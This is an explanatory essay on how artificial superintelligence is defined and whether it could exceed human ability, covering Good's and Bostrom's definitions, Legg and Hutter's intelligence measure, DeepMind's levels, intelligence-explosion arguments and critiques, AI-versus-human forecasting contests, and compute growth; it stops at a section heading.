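# Artificial superintelligence and whether it could solve global problems

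## What superintelligence means and how it differs from general intelligence

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans, or large groups of experts, in nearly every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would only need to be roughly as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. A program like Stockfish, which beats every human at chess but can do nothing else, is a narrow superhuman system and counts as neither.

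The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), found it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help to solve, and gave disease, poverty and environmental destruction as examples. He assumed that the machine would have advanced nanotechnology, which is also hypothetical. Whether his claim is plausible depends partly on how superintelligence is defined. Some definitions include a machine somewhat better than the best chemist, while others require one better than the whole chemical profession, and these two machines would differ in what they could do.

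### Good's machine and Bostrom's intellect

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Irving John Good (1965) described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far outdo even the cleverest person at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the later idea of a technological singularity to this passage. Good believed that human survival depended on building the machine early. He also made what now looks like a good guess, that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

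The argument depends mostly on the word "all" in the definition. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities it covers, so any machine that meets the definition could start an intelligence explosion. A machine that surpassed everyone at everything except designing machines would not start one.

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) relaxed "all" to "practically every field", requiring a superintelligence to be much smarter than the best human brains in these fields, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The 2003 paper repeats the definition almost word for word. Both versions leave open what a superintelligence is made of, so it could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. The 1998 paper also leaves open whether it is conscious.

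The named abilities show that a superintelligence would be more than a very fast calculator. Scientific creativity is the ability to find good questions, form new concepts and hypotheses, and devise ways to test them. Social skill is the ability to understand, persuade, negotiate with and cooperate with other minds. A superintelligence would need scientific creativity to cure a disease and social skill to get governments to pay for the cure.

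Bostrom then ruled out some obvious candidates. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does not qualify because it was smart only at chess, and even there it was not vastly better than the best humans. Corporations and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but in Bostrom's view they are too loosely integrated to count as one intellect, and they do worse than a single person in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

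The conversation example is somewhat unfair, since a community can appoint a spokesperson. The distinction depends on integration, which comes in degrees. A tightly enough integrated network of computers would qualify as a superintelligence, while a loose network of people does not, but Bostrom offers no way to measure how integrated a network is.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines the term more loosely, as an intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". This definition makes the comparison with humans in general rather than the best human brains, and it drops the three named abilities. Read literally, it could include a machine that greatly outperformed the average person everywhere but still trailed the top specialists. The book is hardly about such a machine, however, and it distinguishes forms of superintelligence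 based on speed, numbers and quality of thought.

### A whole research field as the yardstick

Bostrom did not count the scientific community as a superintelligence, but a more recent definition uses large groups of experts as the benchmark. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" for one that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than that group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, it would outdo 200,000 person-years of work within a year.

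The starting date is fixed at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, which raises the threshold for "better than humans." In the extreme case, a group of experts could first build an ASI and then give it the task. Genewein and colleagues note that ten years of work starting from 2010 would not be enough to do that. They also considered calling a system superintelligent once a large group of humans could add nothing to its performance. They rejected this definition because the bar might be much higher and because readers might wrongly conclude that people would have no role left. People would still be needed to get outputs that people find worthwhile.

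The ASI is measured against the best the imagined group could do. If one brilliant individual would do better alone than any committee, the ASI has to outperform that individual, which addresses Bostrom's point that organizations are bad at some things. The ASI may itself be a collective of millions of copies of one system, so how integrated it is matters only if it affects the results.

A wide range of ability lies between the median human and an entire research field. Genewein and colleagues concede that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no higher, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, because no human is an expert in everything. They do not name this intermediate system.

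### Intelligence as a score

Such rough definitions are good enough, on their view, because a single scale lies underneath. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter supplied it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal sentence: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turn the sentence into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

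Here $\pi$ is the agent, meaning any rule that determines the next action from the history so far. An environment, $\mu$, returns an observation and a reward after each action. The rewards define the goal, so a game of chess, a puzzle and an exam can all be environments. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$, with the total capped at 1. $E$ is the set of all such environments that a computer program can describe, and $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum, $\Upsilon$, is the agent's universal intelligence.

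The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favor simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, almost everyone expects 10 to follow 2, 4, 6, 8, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those numbers and gives 58 next. The weighting favors agents that expect the simpler pattern.

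Deep Blue scores poorly on this measure because it earns a high reward only in the chess environment, which carries little weight, and very little elsewhere. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have paid off would score higher. The scoring method therefore excludes narrow systems by itself, whereas Bostrom had to write that exclusion into his definition.

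The formula also makes intelligence a continuum. An agent that does slightly better in slightly more environments scores slightly higher, and there is no score at which AGI or ASI begins. The maximum possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and always takes the action with the greatest expected reward. Genewein and colleagues call this endpoint universal AI and place ASI somewhere below it.

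Nobody can compute a machine's position on the scale, because $K$ is incomputable. To be sure of having the shortest program for an environment, one would have to check what all the shorter programs do, but some of them never stop running, and no general procedure can identify which. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives this problem, known as the halting problem, as the reason that universal intelligence is incomputable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) accordingly treats the formula as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

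It may also be the wrong average. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that performance across all computable worlds may not be what matters in ours. $K$ also depends on which reference computer runs the programs. Theorists usually dismiss the difference as a constant, but it may matter in practice.

### Levels of AGI and "powerful AI"

Something usable needs rungs. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, also from Google DeepMind, rate systems by performance and by generality. Above level 0, which is no AI at all, performance has five levels:

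- Level 1, Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human.
- Level 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso"): at least the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, Superhuman: better than 100% of humans.

Morris and colleagues also class AI systems as narrow or general. A general system can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. ASI is a general system at level 5. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is at level 5 but narrow. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as a general system at level 1.

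A system is rated by the minimum level it reaches on most tasks, so excelling at a few does not raise its rating. Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarizes a critique by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who objected to treating generality as all or nothing and proposed five levels of it.

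Morris and colleagues do not require an ASI to have physical skills, and they rate systems by what they can do, whether or not anyone has deployed them. An ASI in their sense could therefore exist without a laboratory, a robot or any users. Their standard is also lower than the one in *From AGI to ASI*, since beating every individual at a task is easier than beating thousands of them working together.

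Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" because "AGI" and "superintelligence" carry "sci-fi baggage and hype", as quoted in Arena Magazine. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It also works far faster than a human and runs in millions of copies, making it "a country of geniuses in a data center". Arena Magazine remarks that this will still sound like science fiction to almost everyone outside the AI community. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) repeats the definition, and Fortune (2026) reported the essay's claim that such systems could arrive within one to two years.

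This definition separates how good one mind is from how fast it runs and how many copies there are. A single copy might be only a little smarter than the best humans, which would not be enough to meet Bostrom's definition. Millions of copies might still outdo a research field if they coordinate as well as the imagined experts do. Amodei's open-ended list of fields names biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing, but not persuasion or negotiation.

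The table shows how the definitions sort the same candidates.

| Definition | AlphaFold | The scientific community | A machine at the median human level on most cognitive tasks | A machine far better than any individual in nearly every field | A machine better than whole research fields in nearly every field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | No | No | No | Only if it has no gaps | Only if it has no gaps |
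| Superintelligence, 1998 and 2003 (Bostrom) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, if integrated enough to be one intellect |
| ASI, level 5 general (Morris and colleagues) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | No | No | No | Yes, if fast and easy to copy | Yes, if fast and easy to copy |
| AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | Well above the bar | Well above the bar |
| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | No | No; it is the yardstick | No | Not necessarily | Yes, if also about ten times faster |

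None of this matches the usage of the US government, which since an executive order of September 2026 has told its agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*

### The trouble with "human-level"

Every definition in the table measures machines against people, who are a poor standard. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point. Humans differ in culture, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities into a total and no fixed limit on resources. Humans are also not general in any formal sense. They fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines, and they manage everyday language because long exposure has adapted them to it. Majumdar considers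 the claim that a system is an AGI undefined, rather than false, until the speaker specifies the tasks, how likely each one is, the measure of success and the resources allowed. Even then, a small change in the mix of tasks can make the claim fail.

Google DeepMind's own papers use different human baselines. Genewein and colleagues equate their median human with the Competent level, but Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. The median person, for example, knows almost no organic chemistry, far less than the median chemist. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third baseline, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

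Genewein and colleagues accept that the human threshold moves, but argue that rough terms are enough because nobody needs the exact score at which AGI or ASI begins, as long as the two are far apart on a continuum. This seems right for ASI, since a system that outperforms entire research fields exceeds the threshold whether the reference person is a median adult or a trained chemist. The argument is weaker for AGI, where the choice of baseline can change whether a system qualifies. It also doesn't address Majumdar's point about tasks. If a machine is far ahead of the whole mathematical profession but worse than a competent mediator at settling a border dispute, its place on the continuum depends on how much each task counts.

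There are few good tests of the abilities that Bostrom named. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties and would rank a system against a sample of people on each. They include social cognition but report large gaps in the existing tests of it. They leave out creativity because people disagree about how to define it and judgments of quality are subjective and vary by field. Even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, since no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. Its scores would be little help in comparing it with the best scientists, let alone with tens of thousands of them.

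### Where the strongest models stand

In December 2026 the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones that they have not released. Their abilities are uneven. Genewein and colleagues, in a version of their report that includes results from the autumn, list AI runs that proved that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time under an outside force, generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Mathematicians had failed for decades to solve the fluid-flow problem, so AI can already solve some problems that an entire field could not, and it meets the part of Amodei's definition about proving unsolved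 theorems. Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough for AGI, with clear weaknesses in continual learning, very long-context tasks and robust planning. No public model is an ASI under any definition in the table.

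## How a machine could exceed human ability, and by how much

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three ways a machine could outdo people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it can be improved by adding more of them or organizing them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the chapter, compares these to the ways one baker can be better than another, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

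For some tasks, making one person faster helps more than adding people. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at normal speed would find it only slightly sooner than one. The guide infers that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, since it can do the parts of a job one after another and loses no time to communication. A group can draw on people with different knowledge, though a fast mind could also try several approaches in turn.

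Bostrom argued that each form could eventually produce the other two. A fast mind, for example, could spend its extra time designing a better mind. All three could therefore eventually solve the same problems. This assumes that a mind of human quality, given enough time, can work out how to build a better one.

### Advantages of digital minds

Much of the argument that machines could exceed human ability is based on hardware. Bostrom estimates that electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. Engineers can also keep adding hardware to a computer, while the skull limits the size of a brain. But thought may not speed up in proportion to the components, because a brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once and a large language model performs billions of arithmetic operations to produce a single word.

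Copying may matter more than raw speed. It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a scientist, and the next scientist has to start from the beginning. Anyone with enough hardware can duplicate a trained AI exactly, including everything it has learned. Genewein and colleagues point out that its operators can also back it up, pause it and start more copies when they need them. Copies can also pool what they learn. If they are similar enough, they can exchange the adjustments that training makes to their internal connections. However, an agent may not be able to learn from a record of what another agent did if the record leaves out why the other agent did it.

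Memory is another difference. Current models can take in several books in seconds and have memorized large parts of the internet, and Genewein and colleagues doubt that this is close to the limit. The computing cost of a given AI workload is also falling, by their estimate at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

Digital minds also have drawbacks. Analog computation, which brains use, could in principle need less energy. Neil Lawrence, whose argument Genewein and colleagues discuss, suggests that people think in abstractions because they can communicate so little per second. A speaker must compress an idea to get it across, and the listener needs a good model of the speaker to unpack it. A machine that can exchange everything may never need to form such abstractions. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up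 human abstractions, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

### Ten million person-years a year

Suppose a company runs a million copies of an AI that reasons as well as a good researcher and ten times as fast. If the copies worked a researcher's hours, they would do ten million person-years of thinking in a year. UNESCO's *Science Report* (2021) counted about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide in 2018, and at the growth rate of the preceding years there would be about 11 million now. The copies would roughly double the world's research effort. A researcher works perhaps 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so copies that ran without rest would do about 44 million working years, four times the human total.

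A large amount of thinking does not guarantee quick results, because some steps have to wait for others. The computer designer Gene Amdahl described this effect in 1967 for processors working in parallel. Suppose that $N$ copies each work $k$ times as fast as a person, and that a share $s$ of the work consists of steps that must follow one another. Compared with one person working alone, the copies finish sooner by a factor of

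$$\frac{k}{s + (1-s)/N}$$

Suppose a problem needs 1,000 person-years of thought, 50 of which must be done in sequence, so the sequential share is $s = 0.05$. A million copies working at ten times human speed would finish the parallel part in under an hour, but the sequential part would take them five years. They would solve the problem only 200 times faster than one person, although they could do ten million times as much thinking in the same time. Adding another million copies would save about 25 minutes, while doubling the speed of the original million would save two and a half years.

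Copies of one system also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each copy estimates some quantity and someone averages the answers. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ estimates are worth only

$$\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Even with a correlation of 0.01, a million copies are worth about 100 independent thinkers. This applies to pooled judgments. Copies that work on different parts of a problem lose much less, and their operators can make them more diverse by training or instructing them differently.

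The copies would also have to coordinate. A million copies form about 500 billion pairs, so they can't all confer with one another, and a person or system has to divide the work and pass on what matters. Shared memory and shared learning should make this easier for machines than for a human profession, but moving and storing data still takes time and hardware, and a copy that reads everything the others write has no time for its own work.

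Live Science (September 2026), in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found the proof about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. Their combined running time was about 100 years, a hundred-thousandth of the ten million years in the example. Mathematics is a favorable case, however, because the agents needed no laboratory, could check their work as they went, and started from decades of published research.

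In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, Phil Goetz reports that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, about as fast as the number of scientists grew. Goetz blames the way science is organized, arguing that the community cannot absorb or even notice most of what it produces, so adding scientists now accomplishes almost nothing. But the estimate comes from four lists of important advances, and such lists may name a similar number per generation regardless of how many occurred. A physicist in the same discussion thinks the problems got harder. The first graphene experiment, which led to a Nobel Prize, was fairly simple. A few years later, a publishable experiment in the field required stacking graphene and boron nitride, placing wires at exact points and destroying the material underneath, all without spoiling the surface.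 The physicist also strongly doubts that science at the scale of the 1700s would progress as fast as it does now.

On either account, ten million extra person-years would fall far short of doubling discoveries if the copies only added to the number of researchers. The copies would achieve more if they were also better organized, or if each one thought better than the people it joined.

### The case for better thinking

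The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that quality would rise as well. The argument can be put in three steps:

1. If people build a human-level AI, they will do it by an "extendible" method, meaning one that they can readily improve to get more intelligent systems.
2. They will then extend the method and get an AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Good's intelligence explosion will then begin, with each AI designing a more intelligent successor.

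The result is a system as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Chalmers allowed that "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to stop, could interrupt the process at any step.

Step 1 depends on how people reach human-level AI. Reproduction creates human intelligence, but parents can't adjust it to have a child twice as clever. A faithful simulation of a human brain might have the same problem, since its builders could run it faster without understanding how to make it think better. Machine learning is much easier to improve. Developers have done so for over a decade with more computing power, more data and better algorithms, and they don't have to understand a model in detail to train a stronger one.

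Step 2 would fail if the method stopped working just at the human level, but there is little reason to expect that. Birth and the energy that a body can spare limit the size of the human brain, but neither limits a data center. In chess and Go, programs passed the best players without a visible pause. Genewein and colleagues also think a plateau at or near human intelligence is unlikely, at least for collectives of AI systems. It is harder to dismiss the weaker concern that a method that learns from human work could run short of good examples near the top of the human range. It would then have to learn from its own trials, which works best where answers can be checked reliably.

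Step 3 needs the most support. Chalmers assumed that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each AI designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, on some agreed scale, then after 25 rounds the newest one scores more than ten times as high as the first. But if the gains halve each time, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started. Deciding between these two cases requires evidence on scaling and self-improvement. Even in the second case, the machine would be more intelligent than the best humans, though the gap would be far smaller than the one between those humans and a mouse.

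### Chimpanzees and people

People often cite chimpanzees to show how much a modest improvement in a brain can bring. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has broadly the same parts. Yet humans have built nuclear reactors, and it seems unlikely that a billion chimpanzees, or one thinking a thousand times faster, ever would. If so, speed and numbers can't make up for some differences in the quality of thinking, and a similar step above human intelligence might be possible.

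It is less clear how much of the difference lies in the individual brain. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann et al., 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees with 105 children aged two and a half on the same set of tests. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on space, quantities and causes, but far better on social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. This suggests that early humans gained less from raw reasoning than from the ability to learn from one another, which let knowledge build up over generations. If so, much of the gap between a chimpanzee and an engineer comes from discoveries other people made over thousands of years.

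The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), goes further and denies that there is another step of this kind. He argues that people are universal explainers, meaning that a person could understand whatever any mind can, given enough time and memory. A machine could still be faster and hold more in memory. Deutsch may be right in principle, but a theory that a person would need ten thousand years to grasp is out of reach in practice, and Bostrom defines quality superintelligence only by what people can do in practice.

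### Does ability reside in brains or in culture?

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that intelligence depends on culture as well as the brain. Chollet started from the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Intelligence therefore has to specialize in some kind of problem, and human intelligence specializes in the problems of being human. A brain also needs a body and a society to develop, since children who grow up without human contact do not acquire normal human abilities. Most people with extremely high IQs lead unremarkable lives, which suggests that something other than brainpower limits what they achieve. Most of what people can do comes from language, books, tools and institutions, so a very good brain placed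 in the same surroundings would soon be limited by them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered in *A Reply to Francois Chollet on Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that the theorem averages over worlds that mostly have no order, where the past is no guide to the future. Our world is highly ordered, which allows some learners to do better than others across a very wide range of problems. Humans do better than chimpanzees at most things that either would want to do, including many, like space travel, that nothing in human evolution prepared them for.

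Chimpanzees are also a good test of the claim about surroundings. In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg took a young chimpanzee, Gua, into his home and raised her alongside his infant son for nine months. Gua did well at first but never learned to talk. Her vocal tract may partly explain this, but later attempts to teach apes sign language did not produce anything like human conversation either. Human abilities require a human environment, but that environment was not enough to give them to Gua, so the brain must make a large difference too. As for IQ, the people Chollet compared all have brains of similar size and design, and small effects within that narrow range are weak evidence about what a very different mind could do.

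A model trained on much of the internet starts with more of civilization's written knowledge than anyone could read in a lifetime. A machine can sometimes do without this knowledge. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, began with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But the rules of Go provide a perfect simulation of the environment. Chollet's argument still largely applies to knowledge that nobody has written down and to work that depends on laboratories and other people.

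### More than one dimension

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objected to the idea of "smarter than humans" in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He described intelligence as a bundle of abilities that different minds have in different proportions. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which most people couldn't, and pocket calculators have been better than us at arithmetic for decades, yet neither is simply above or below a human. Kelly also cited the engineers' rule that one can't optimize everything at once. He argued that a mind that is better at one thing has to give something up elsewhere, so future AIs will be many kinds of specialist.

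Kelly is right that no single scale of intelligence runs from squirrel to human to machine. Legg and Hutter's score doesn't contradict this, because it combines many abilities into one number only by choosing how much each one counts. But we can say that a machine surpasses us without such a scale. If it does better on every ability that matters for a task, it is better at the task no matter how much each ability counts. This is why most definitions of superintelligence require superiority in nearly every field.

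Kelly's point about trade-offs is stronger, but it holds only for a fixed budget. A car designer who has to choose between speed and carrying capacity can get both with a bigger engine. Brains have to run on about 20 watts, while a data center can use hundreds of megawatts. An AI system may also contain thousands of specialized components and use whichever one a problem needs. His objection still holds as a warning that a machine could be far ahead of us in many abilities for years while trailing in one that some important problem depends on.

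### Tools and the room above skilled humans

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that people today hardly differ biologically from people who lived before agriculture, but have vastly more power because they have better knowledge and tools, including AI. A fair test would therefore compare a machine with people who also have the latest machines. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's economic effects to take decades, because organizations adopt new technology slowly.

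Tools do raise the human baseline, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge by including a 2010 cutoff in their definition. But a human working with a machine outperforms the machine alone only as long as the human adds something. For some years, a strong chess player with a computer could beat a computer playing alone. Today's engines are so far ahead that human advice is more likely to hurt than help. Genewein and colleagues expect faster computers to benefit people too, but to benefit AI systems disproportionately.

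Narayanan and Kapoor think there are "relatively few" real-world tasks on which AI can outperform people by as much as it does in chess. In many others, the outcome depends partly on chance, so some error is unavoidable however intelligent the predictor is. They call this the irreducible error and believe that skilled people are already close to it. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

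Machine proofs in 2026 showed that mathematics has more room to exceed human ability than "relatively few" might suggest. Forecasting has a limit, but it is hard to tell where. Chaos rules out a useful forecast of the weather on a particular day six months from now. Experienced forecasters in 1990 could have mistaken their own performance for the limit, yet forecasts for six days ahead are much better now.

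In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but admits he has thought about this prediction longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation. He suggests treating it as a test. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then levels off, perhaps the human level really is special, and the same may be true of research and persuasion. If AI goes far beyond them, people should expect the same in other skills.

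### What the forecasting contests show

The best human comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs regular contests between AI programs and a team of ten professional forecasters, the "Pros". *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 round, in which 173 bots answered 297 questions on subjects including politics, economics, technology and sports. A typical question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered 99 of the questions. They had three days for each, and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the Pros' answers. Metaculus selected the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros had not answered, so that a bot could not be selected for getting lucky against the Pros, and then combined their forecasts.

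On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of $p_{\text{bots}}/p_{\text{Pros}}$, where each $p$ is the probability that a team gave to the actual outcome. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the averages per question for all six rounds.

| Round | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically significant lead for the Pros |
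|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If all the questions had been yes-or-no, a score of −20.03 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. A score of −0.26 would mean about 0.25% less, and two equally good teams would differ by at least that much 93.5% of the time by chance. Individual Pros still have an edge. In the summer round, four of the ten beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

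This comes close to the contest that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, since the Pros are trained and work as a team, though the questions go well beyond geopolitics. Their prediction has held so far, as the bots have caught up with the Pros but have not pulled ahead. The results would look the same, however, if the bots were about to overtake the Pros. The change between spring and summer is too small to tell a plateau from a slow rise, and the margin of error in the spring round ran from a Pro lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37.

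A larger benchmark, ForecastBench, also points to a tie. Its two kinds of question count equally. A program generates dataset questions, which ask about the future course of statistics such as share prices or economic indicators. Market questions come from forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events, which take more judgment. The benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

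Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains that, on the benchmark's scale of 0 to 100%, someone who always gives even odds scores 50% and someone with perfect foresight scores 100%. The AI company Lightning Rod put the superforecasters' median at 69.3% in early July. No one knows the highest attainable score. If many of the events are partly random, nobody could get near 100%, and the room for improvement would be smaller than the gap between the superforecasters' median and a perfect score.

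In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment disputes the parity claim on the grounds that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the benchmark compares AI systems that keep improving with a fixed human result. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the same weakness among its caveats, because it has to estimate statistically how the superforecasters would have done on newer questions, and the estimate gets less reliable over time. It planned a new human round for the fall. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is sound. The Metaculus result is better evidence because it uses human forecasts from this year.

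Dominus (2026) reports results consistent with a nearby ceiling. On market questions, ForecastBench gives each participant the current market price, which already reflects the opinion of a crowd. It had tested 527 forecasters as of August 11. Among those with enough resolved questions to judge, 442 did worse than the market price, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Either little more was knowable, or the forecasters and the market's traders were all missing the same things.

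Even if machines only match people in accuracy, they are much faster and cheaper. Alexander asked a commercial AI forecaster how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. It produced an estimate of 7% in five minutes, citing 212 sources, and cost $8. A rival system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster 5–10%. A team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars. The founder of one AI forecasting company told Alexander that its program had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, but that the easy money there was now gone. Alexander attributes such gains partly to a program's ability to search hundreds of markets for mispriced bets every week.

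Speed can also improve the forecasts themselves. A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville, who now works with one of the AI forecasting companies, has come to believe that what people call judgment is often a substitute for analysis that would take them too long. A model can do in half an hour the research that would take de Neufville a week, and for one question an AI forecaster read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Bostrom expected speed to improve quality in this way. Adding more bots helped less. In the summer round at Metaculus, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than a team of only the ten best.

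The contests leave out the kind of forecast that would be most useful for solving problems. A government that wants to reduce crime needs to know what would happen under each policy it could choose. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted in November still placed them below the top superforecasters. To measure progress, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

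## Whether ability keeps growing with scale

Developers have improved AI systems mostly by using more computing power and by using it more efficiently. Effective compute combines the two: it is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three factors:

- Hardware: a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, a rate that has held for six decades.
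- Spending: investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the past decade.
- Algorithms: the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year.

The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10 times a year. The figure for algorithms is uncertain. A newer estimate for recent models is sixfold, which would raise the total to about 22. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

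If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year for another ten years, it would reach ten billion times today's level. Spending is the factor least likely to keep up, because ten more years at the same rate would multiply it by more than 9,000. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year, or about 3.4 million over ten years.

### From computing power to ability

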